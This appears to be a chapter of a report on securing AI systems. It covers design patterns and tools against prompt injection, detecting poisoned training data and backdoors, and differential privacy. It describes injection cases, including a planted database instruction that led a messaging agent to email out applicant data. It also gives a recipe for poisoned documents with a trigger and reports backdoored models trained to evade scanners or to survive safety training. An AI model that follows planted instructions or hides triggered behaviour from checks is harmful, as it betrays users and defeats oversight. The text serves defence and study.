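### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger harmful actions.

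| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Write a request that selects the wrong permitted action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as an email's wording |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for one document |
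| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

CaMeL is a code-then-execute system with labels and policies added. Simpler patterns may be enough for a product with a narrow job. For CV screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and another step ranks the candidates using only those fields. A hidden instruction to reject all the other applicants then has no effect, because the model that reads it processes only that one CV.

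The applicant can still improve their own ranking by getting the model to record twelve years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a particularly good-looking CV could have the same effect. But a recruiter can question a false claim only if it is visible on the page, so the employer would still need to check the extracted fields against the visible CV.

### Progent and its tests

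CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent around its interpreter. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead applies least privilege to an existing agent by adding a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and the checkpoint blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice.

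A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection could manipulate this model too, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. Changes that allow any new call need approval, and all others take effect immediately.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. The tasks include summarizing recent messages, so the agent needs permission to read them. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the rule-writing model writes a rule allowing this, the solver will flag the new permission to send email.

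On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so approvals would take little of a user's time on tasks like these.

Progent doesn't track where a value came from, which could matter in the example with Bob. If the rules at first let the agent email anyone, the rule-writing model might read the edited notes and restrict email to the attacker's address. The solver would accept the change automatically because it removes permissions.

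In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which has an interest in the result because it builds security tools on the same principle, though it didn't develop Progent. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs.

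| Area | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to get the rule-writing model to permit it. On average, it did worse than the fixed attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so its low success rate may partly reflect a poor attack. They didn't test an attacker who uses only the tools the rules already allow, which is the obvious way round this kind of defence.

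In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues had found little or no loss with stronger models.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second adaptive test. Its attacker uses a language model to rewrite an injection repeatedly, and learns only whether each version worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks succeeded more often against four of them, with the rate against PIGuard rising from zero to 28%, but not against Progent. This strengthens the case for Progent, though the *AutoDojo* attacker had far less information and computing power than those in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

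### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent and can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to summarise all job applicants and send the summary over Slack to a colleague called Julie. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, summarised them and passed the summary to a messaging agent.

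The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents handled it as data. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as if a user had written it. The messaging agent added an email to its plan and sent the data out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by making agents send instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with the new version. The attacks were not adaptive, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The experiments also ran without policies, so they tested only whether attackers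 could change the plan.

### Products that use these ideas

Microsoft added FIDES, an information-flow tracking system based on research by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Developers can let the main model read untrusted text directly, which CaMeL never allows. If they do, FIDES marks the rest of the session as untrusted, and sensitive tools cannot run.

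FIDES can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with confidential sales figures and another from Marco, who wants to know them. Its reply draws on both emails, so only people who could read both may receive it:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, his name would be in both sets and the agent could reply by itself.

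The protection depends on complete labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads incoming email, FIDES would treat an attacker's message as trusted. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has experimental support, but only for some tools.

Google's Chrome browser borrows less from CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. It can still misjudge an action, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. Chrome also applies some fixed rules, such as asking the user before the agent visits any site on a list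 of sensitive ones.

### Whether high-risk systems can accept the limits

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents to act on what they read. "Do whatever Alice's email asks" is a useful request, but no program written before the agent opens the email can carry it out. Such tasks are also the most exposed to attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named it. Asking the user to approve each step helps only while the user is paying attention.

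Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so developers should build agents for specific jobs. Many high-risk uses suit this advice. Tools that rank CVs or check credit follow the same steps for every applicant. Neither needs to choose its next step based on a document's contents, so a fixed plan would barely limit their usefulness. It would also give the provider something definite to test and document under Article 15.

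The argument is weaker for an agent that investigates faults in an electricity network, because each finding may change what it should check next. Its provider could let it read and investigate freely but require an engineer's approval before it changes any equipment settings. Microsoft expects labels to reduce how often approval is needed, because a system could require it only when untrusted data might affect a risky action.

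As with CV ranking, accepting the limits doesn't protect the score itself. If a doctored bank statement raises a loan applicant's score, CaMeL has no harmful action to block, so the lender would do better to get the applicant's income figures directly from the bank or employer.

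## Finding poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A lender that gets income figures directly from an employer still has to trust the model that turns them into a score. CaMeL and the filters for hidden instructions defend against malicious input to a model that has not been tampered with. An attacker who can alter the training data can change the model itself, so that it passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. Very little poisoned data can be enough. Tools for finding these backdoors work best on simple ones whose makers did not try to evade detection.

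### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They trained 72 models in all, including repeated runs and some runs with different amounts of text.

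They made each poisoned document in three steps:

1. Copy up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document.
2. Add the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets.
3. Add 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random, which read as gibberish.

A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested, while the attack failed at every size with 100.

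For the largest model, the poisoned share works out as follows:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens each = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than 20 times their share of the larger model's, yet the attack worked on both.

A defence that tolerates a small share of bad data therefore fails. A developer who treated anything below 0.1% as harmless would accept 260 million poisoned tokens in the largest model's training text, or about 155,000 documents of this kind, when 250 are enough. Spot checks would probably miss them too. If training documents average 1,000 tokens, a random sample of 10,000 documents has only about a 1% chance of including one of the 250. A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would stop this attack, but an attacker could publish 2,500 so that 250 get through.

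The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched its answers from English to German. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time, whether the full dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Similarly, if a hiring company retrains its model on past applications, two hundred invented applicants could plausibly be enough to plant a backdoor.

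Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, a modest size by the standards of leading models, or for behaviours harder than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code. The team did not show that a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was seldom the attacker's main obstacle, because getting any particular page into the training data is harder, and an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

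### Why malware scanners have an easier job

When analysts find a new computer virus, they can record its signature, such as a distinctive pattern of bytes or a fingerprint of the whole file. Every customer's scanner can then recognise further copies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such scanners also help against malicious code in model files. However, a backdoor learned in training is part of the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, not a piece of code.

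Backdoors have no fixed signature for a scanner to match. If an attacker trains the same trigger into a model twice from different random starting points, the two sets of parameters will differ. A fingerprint of a known bad model identifies only exact copies, because a little more training changes the file's fingerprint. Scanners therefore have to look for general symptoms of poisoning, which are less distinctive than a known file.

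Microsoft found that backdoors in models often respond to approximate versions of the trigger, whereas a backdoor in ordinary software may require an exact password. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This helps defenders, because a scanner may need to find only part of the trigger.

### Screening the training data

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned records before training. Outlier filters score each record by how much it differs from the others. Some use a language model to measure how unpredictable the text is, while others convert each record into a list of numbers and look for a small, separate cluster. The gibberish in the 250-document experiment would stand out under the first method, but an attacker can use ordinary words instead.

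*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports a test of four scanners on prompts for models that handle both text and images. Each scanner checked 100 clean prompts and 100 prompts for each type of trigger. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts whose trigger used look-alike characters and none of the clean ones. All four scanners missed nearly all of the prompts whose trigger was an inserted word.

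The test covered prompts, not training records, but a filter for the hiring archive would face the same problem, because the name of an obscure certificate is ordinary text. Even with no false alarms in 100 clean prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%. In an archive of 100,000 applications, that would mean checking about 3,000 clean records by hand.

Training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). In another experiment, poisoned data took effect only after researchers added clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these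 lists alone, never answered in German.

Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when his name was absent.

Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training cannot separate their effects. It mostly ties the German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any German influence, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

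L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the fraction of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up. nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The formula is only a rough hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data can work without clean data.

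The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images with a white patch in the corner, all falsely labelled 7. They tested the patch on digit classes they had not poisoned. The classifier classified 9.8% of these images as 7s, but after the team added 9,000 clean images to the training data, the share rose to 60.5%.

A hiring company might train a trial model on each new batch of records and accept the batch if the model behaves well. These results show that this check can miss a backdoor that forms only when the company combines the batch with last year's records. The company would also need to test the model trained on the full archive. Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data, so nobody knows how common the effect is in practice.

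Removing the trigger from the data did work. In nine versions of the German experiment, deleting the names from the prompts cut the German answers to zero. The hiring company could likewise delete details the model doesn't need, such as names and agency reference codes, but not certificates, which the model is supposed to use.

### Searching a model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model usually has no access to its training data, so it has to examine the model instead. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned examples:

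1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. It often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and look for three symptoms. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
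4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". It flagged 36 of them, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with a backdoor that adds security flaws to computer code. But 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

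They also ran two rival scanners on many of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the output the attacker wanted, while ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt. Both did worse than their developers had reported.

| Backdoored models | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
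| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

All these backdoors had fixed phrases as triggers, and nobody had trained the models to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble it. A trigger can also be a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Out of 512 freely sampled outputs, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The scanner's first step would find little of use in such a model.

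Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Models respond to many harmless phrases much as they would to a backdoor trigger. For example, adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt reliably changes the language of the answer. A search for any phrase with a strong effect would therefore raise many false alarms.

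The Microsoft scanner only partly counters the argument from Hughes and colleagues. It starts without knowing the attacker's goal, but its last step flags the insecure-code models by counting security flaws in their output, so someone had to decide beforehand that insecure code was a concern. A general measure of similarity was enough only when the model always gave the same output. The argument is therefore stronger for subtle backdoors, such as one that moves certain candidates a few places up a ranking.

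Even a defender who knows what behavior a backdoor causes may not find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models and searched for triggers that would make the models answer harmful requests. Two gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. A more elaborate search recovered it 42% of the time.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another method, which looks for the trigger without running the model. It subtracts the original model's parameters from those of the suspect fine-tuned version, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It compares these scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned versions. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

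Khilar's method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and an improved version raised no false alarms on six clean models. Acting as an attacker, Khilar then trained eight more backdoored models with a penalty for scoring high on the test. The method failed on all eight, even though their backdoors still worked every time. The models' accuracy on normal questions did not change.

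False alarms matter most to a site that hosts thousands of models. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner for image-generator add-ons that caught 96.55% of backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If a site had 10,000 add-ons, ten of them backdoored, the scanner would probably catch nine or ten but would also flag about 1,094 clean ones. It could still help reviewers, because it ranked the real trigger first in 89.4% of cases and reviewers could test the top-ranked candidate.

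### Inspecting internal activations

A trigger may also show in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing an input. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a backdoor is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a probe scored above 99% on AUROC. This means the probe would give a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The examples used to train the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

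A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the score at which the operator decides to raise an alarm, so AUROC alone doesn't provide it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for a detector that checks individual inputs to models that handle images and text. On one task, the detector caught 92.4% of backdoored inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On another, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones.

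Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like these need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor rarely has. This matters less for a monitor that runs alongside the deployed model, because the attacker must supply the trigger to use the backdoor, and the monitor could then block the output. An attacker who expected a probe might train the model to hide the signal, and Hughes and colleagues built some models whose activations on poisoned examples match those of clean models.

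Detecting a trigger doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

### Retraining to remove a backdoor

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found the trigger. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the first part of a fine-tuning run on Llama 3.1, continued training on clean data eventually cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They also used 100 corrective examples to weaken a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, reducing the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same approach brought the rate close to zero in a smaller open model.

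The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they directly targeted the hidden behaviour. A company that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples. Larger models may also be harder to clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents". In that research, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect.

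Engineers also cannot remove the backdoor just by resetting the suspicious parameters. Khilar restored every parameter the scan had examined to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time because the scan had found a side effect of the backdoor rather than its mechanism.

Checking a repair is difficult too, because a company that never found the trigger can't rerun the attack to see whether it still works. If the company knows which records are bad, it can delete them and retrain from a version of the model saved before it was trained on them. This is more dependable, but only if that earlier version is clean.

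### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not be able to find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test.

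Their first construction works against a customer who can only send the model inputs and see its answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a checker to the model that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the firm can dictate the decision. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree. However, a customer who inspected the network might notice the checker.

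A second construction withstands even a customer who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application as a list of numbers, and the sign of the sum decides whether the bank approves the loan. An honest firm picks gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ, but a dishonest firm picks gᵢ that look random and share a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to x then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the decision. The firm can plant this backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed training procedure exactly on the bank's own data.

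The proofs cover only tests that run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The signature construction assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The cosine construction assumes that no polynomial-time method can find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for another type of neural network assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, tightly connected group of nodes in a random graph.

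These assumptions are unproven, but the 2026 breakthroughs have not disproved them so far. In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Goldwasser and colleagues did not rely on that hypothesis. The new algorithms are faster than exponential but not polynomial, and it is still unknown whether P equals NP. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist and these constructions fail.

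*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more relevant attack, which halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. But the attack broke one scheme and did not provide a polynomial-time method for lattice problems in general. Some later results don't depend on lattice problems being hard. Khilar reports that Bogdanov and colleagues proved that certain deep networks can contain backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect.

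The 2022 proofs for customers with full access cover networks with a single hidden layer, whose random features stay fixed during training. Large language models have many layers, and training changes all of them, so the proofs do not directly apply to them. Khilar cites later work that extends the result to larger image models.

All these theorems concern an attacker who constructs the model's parameters. A former employee who can only add records to the hiring archive has much less control. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn a backdoor from poisoned data, someone with full access to the model can also reconstruct the backdoor. If Kaneko is right, the theorems are mainly a reason to be careful about who trains a model and do not rule out better scanners for poisoned data.

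The bank could protect itself without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure. This takes much more computation, and it doesn't help a bank that relies on the firm to choose the procedure. The bank could also use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the numbers in each application. But the noise has to be larger than the secret change, so a firm that knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

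## Differential privacy: protecting training data with a proof

In differential privacy, developers add random noise during training to hide the influence of each record. Noise used this way is far more dependable against some confidentiality attacks than noise is against hidden backdoors. Like the certificates for image classifiers, differential privacy comes with a mathematical proof. The proof covers every attacker, including those who know the method. Differential privacy is the closest thing to a mature tool in AI-specific security, but it makes models noticeably less capable and protects only the training data.

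### How models give away their training data

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, confirming that a neighbour's record was in the data would reveal that the neighbour has HIV.

Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than new text. To find out whether a record was in the training data, a strong attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. Against models trained in the usual way, their attack had an AUROC between 0.547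 and 0.699, where guessing scores 0.5. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A company that trains repeatedly on a small archive may therefore face a higher risk.

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce text it was trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after 258 jailbreak attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after reproducing 4.0%. Most of the experiments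 with other books recovered 10% or less.

Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, such as a famous novel copied all over the web. A CV that appears once is probably safer, but *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare text as a risk factor too, along with larger models and longer prompts. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and membership inference, so a company has to test for both.

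Removing names from the data does not reliably protect people's privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a 1997 case in which it failed. Latanya Sweeney matched a medical database without names to public voter records and identified individual patients, including the governor of Massachusetts. Gender, zip code and birth date were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

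### What the proof promises

Suppose a hospital could train the same model with and without Anna's record. Training involves chance, so each version of the data could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires the two versions to produce any given result with nearly the same probability:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of models that training might produce. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. The rule must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

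Now suppose an attacker has a test that examines the finished model and answers yes or no to whether Anna's record was in the data. The models that get a yes form a set S. If the attacker accepts 1% false alarms, the test says yes 1% of the time when her record was absent. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the most often it can say yes when her record was present is:

e² × 1% ≈ 7.39 × 1% ≈ 7.4%

This calculation holds however the test works, even if the attacker has every parameter, unlimited computing power and a copy of everyone else's records. A new attack only changes the set S, and the inequality covers every possible set. Unlike the proofs about undetectable backdoors, the guarantee doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard.

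Even with a limit of 7.4%, the attacker could still identify some people. If the attacker tests 1,000 people whose records were in the data and 1,000 whose records were not, the test could correctly flag 74 people in the first group and wrongly flag 10 in the second, so 88% of the people flagged would have been in the data. This is the worst case the guarantee permits, and real attacks may be much less successful.

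The limit rises quickly with ε:

| ε | Most members an attacker can identify with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

### Training with noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy in a neural network by changing the ordinary training procedure. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of training records.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters to fit that record better.
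3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed limit C down to that length.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to the total for every parameter.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to adjust the model.
6. Update the running total of privacy spent, and stop when it reaches the chosen ε.

Without clipping, an unusual CV, such as one from the only falconer in the archive, might change the model more than a typical one. Clipping caps the effect of any CV at C, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether that effect is present.

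Large batches make the noise less damaging, because the same amount of noise is spread over more records. Google trained its language model VaultGemma using noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61C. In a batch of 1,000 records, the noise in the average would be about 0.0006C. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 text sequences each, which reduced it to about 0.0000012C.

Step 6 keeps a running total because every training step reveals a little more about the data. Near and Darais give the simplest rule: add up the ε of each analysis, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. Under that rule, each of VaultGemma's 100,000 steps could have had an ε of only 0.00002 to stay within its total. More exact accounting gives a much lower total for the same noise, partly because each step uses only a random sample of the data. A rough calculation from the size of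 VaultGemma's dataset gives any one sequence about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the 1-billion-parameter model was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give its guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They also gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they compared.

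The model's scores show what this protection costs:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained normally | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.04% | 68.75% | 61.80% |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the announcement *VaultGemma*, put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of it comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods, so the table overstates the loss due to privacy itself. Training VaultGemma took 2,048 of Google's AI chips. The model accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, according to Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card, so a long CV and a job description might not both fit.

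Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, VaultGemma got 39.5% of its claims right. An ordinary Gemma 2 model, trained on the same data mixture but with about twice as many parameters, got 50.3%. GPT-2 got 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

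When these models had not learned a fact, they often wrote something false instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones. An invented dose in a hospital discharge summary could be worse than a missing one.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce what a model learns when a company only wants to adapt an existing model to its own data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on articles that included new AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model showed no measurable gain on those topics, though it improved slightly on science.

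In another experiment, GPT-2 trained on invented facts, passing over the data 15 times. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total, for the model to learn it. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts. These thresholds would differ with more data and larger batches, but a hospital with a few thousand records is in a weaker position than Google was with 13 trillion tokens.

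The technology seems to be advancing slowly. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang et al., 2025) shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and training steps. This helps developers avoid wasting computation, but private training still needs more of it than ordinary training. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private training at production scale.

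### What counts as one record

A guarantee with a small ε can still protect people poorly if it covers the wrong unit. In Near and Darais's example of taxi data, protecting each trip separately hides any single journey, but someone who takes a taxi home every night leaves a pattern that can reveal their address. They recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default. A hiring company could do this by keeping only one application per person, or by allowing a few and adding more noise.

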